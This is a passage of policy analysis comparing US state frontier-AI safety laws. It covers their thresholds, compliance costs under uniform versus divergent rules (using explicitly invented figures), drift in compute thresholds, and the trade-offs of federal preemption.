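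*An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the trade association CCIA, lists several differences between the two states' policies. New York's bill at the time had a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, against California's 50, and its fines went up to $30 million. CCIA also argued that both states were wrong to focus on large developers, since smaller companies can build or modify risky models, and that compulsory audits would add cost without improving safety.

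New York removed most of those differences in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three state laws as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The complaint about a patchwork of state laws therefore doesn't fit the current laws well, but it could become accurate.

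To illustrate the forecast with invented figures, suppose a developer spends $2 million a year on reports for one state. Another state that copies the first state's rules would add $100,000, mostly for lawyers and filing. A state with its own definitions and tests would add $1 million.

| Ten states with | Yearly cost | Share of $600 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
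| Nearly identical laws | $2.9 million | 0.48% | 0.015% |
| Different definitions and tests | $11 million | 1.8% | 0.055% |

Differences between the laws almost quadruple the cost. A very large developer would hardly notice, but a company just above the revenue threshold would, and it would be paying to write up the same risks ten times. The paperwork also takes time away from testing, because the engineers who complete the forms are often the people who would otherwise run the tests.

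State laws could come to differ even if they start with the same text. The Reason Foundation says that training efficiency often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, four years later a developer could train an equally capable model with an eighth of the computing power. Each state would have to lower its computing threshold to keep covering such models, and the states might not all choose the same number.

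Some variation between states is useful, however, because it lets legislatures compare approaches, which they couldn't do with one national rule from the start. CSIS describes the states as laboratories for different approaches to AI law. If audits in Illinois catch errors that went unnoticed in California, other legislatures can require audits too.

A federal law could remove most of the duplication without losing the information. The House draft comes fairly close. Its rules for frontier models closely track the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and cover safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. But a federal law that overrides the states can also lower the standard, which the argument against a patchwork of state laws does not justify. Bommasani and colleagues recount that weaker federal rules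 on tobacco displaced stronger state efforts, and that the delay in acting on the science led to missed opportunities to protect public health.
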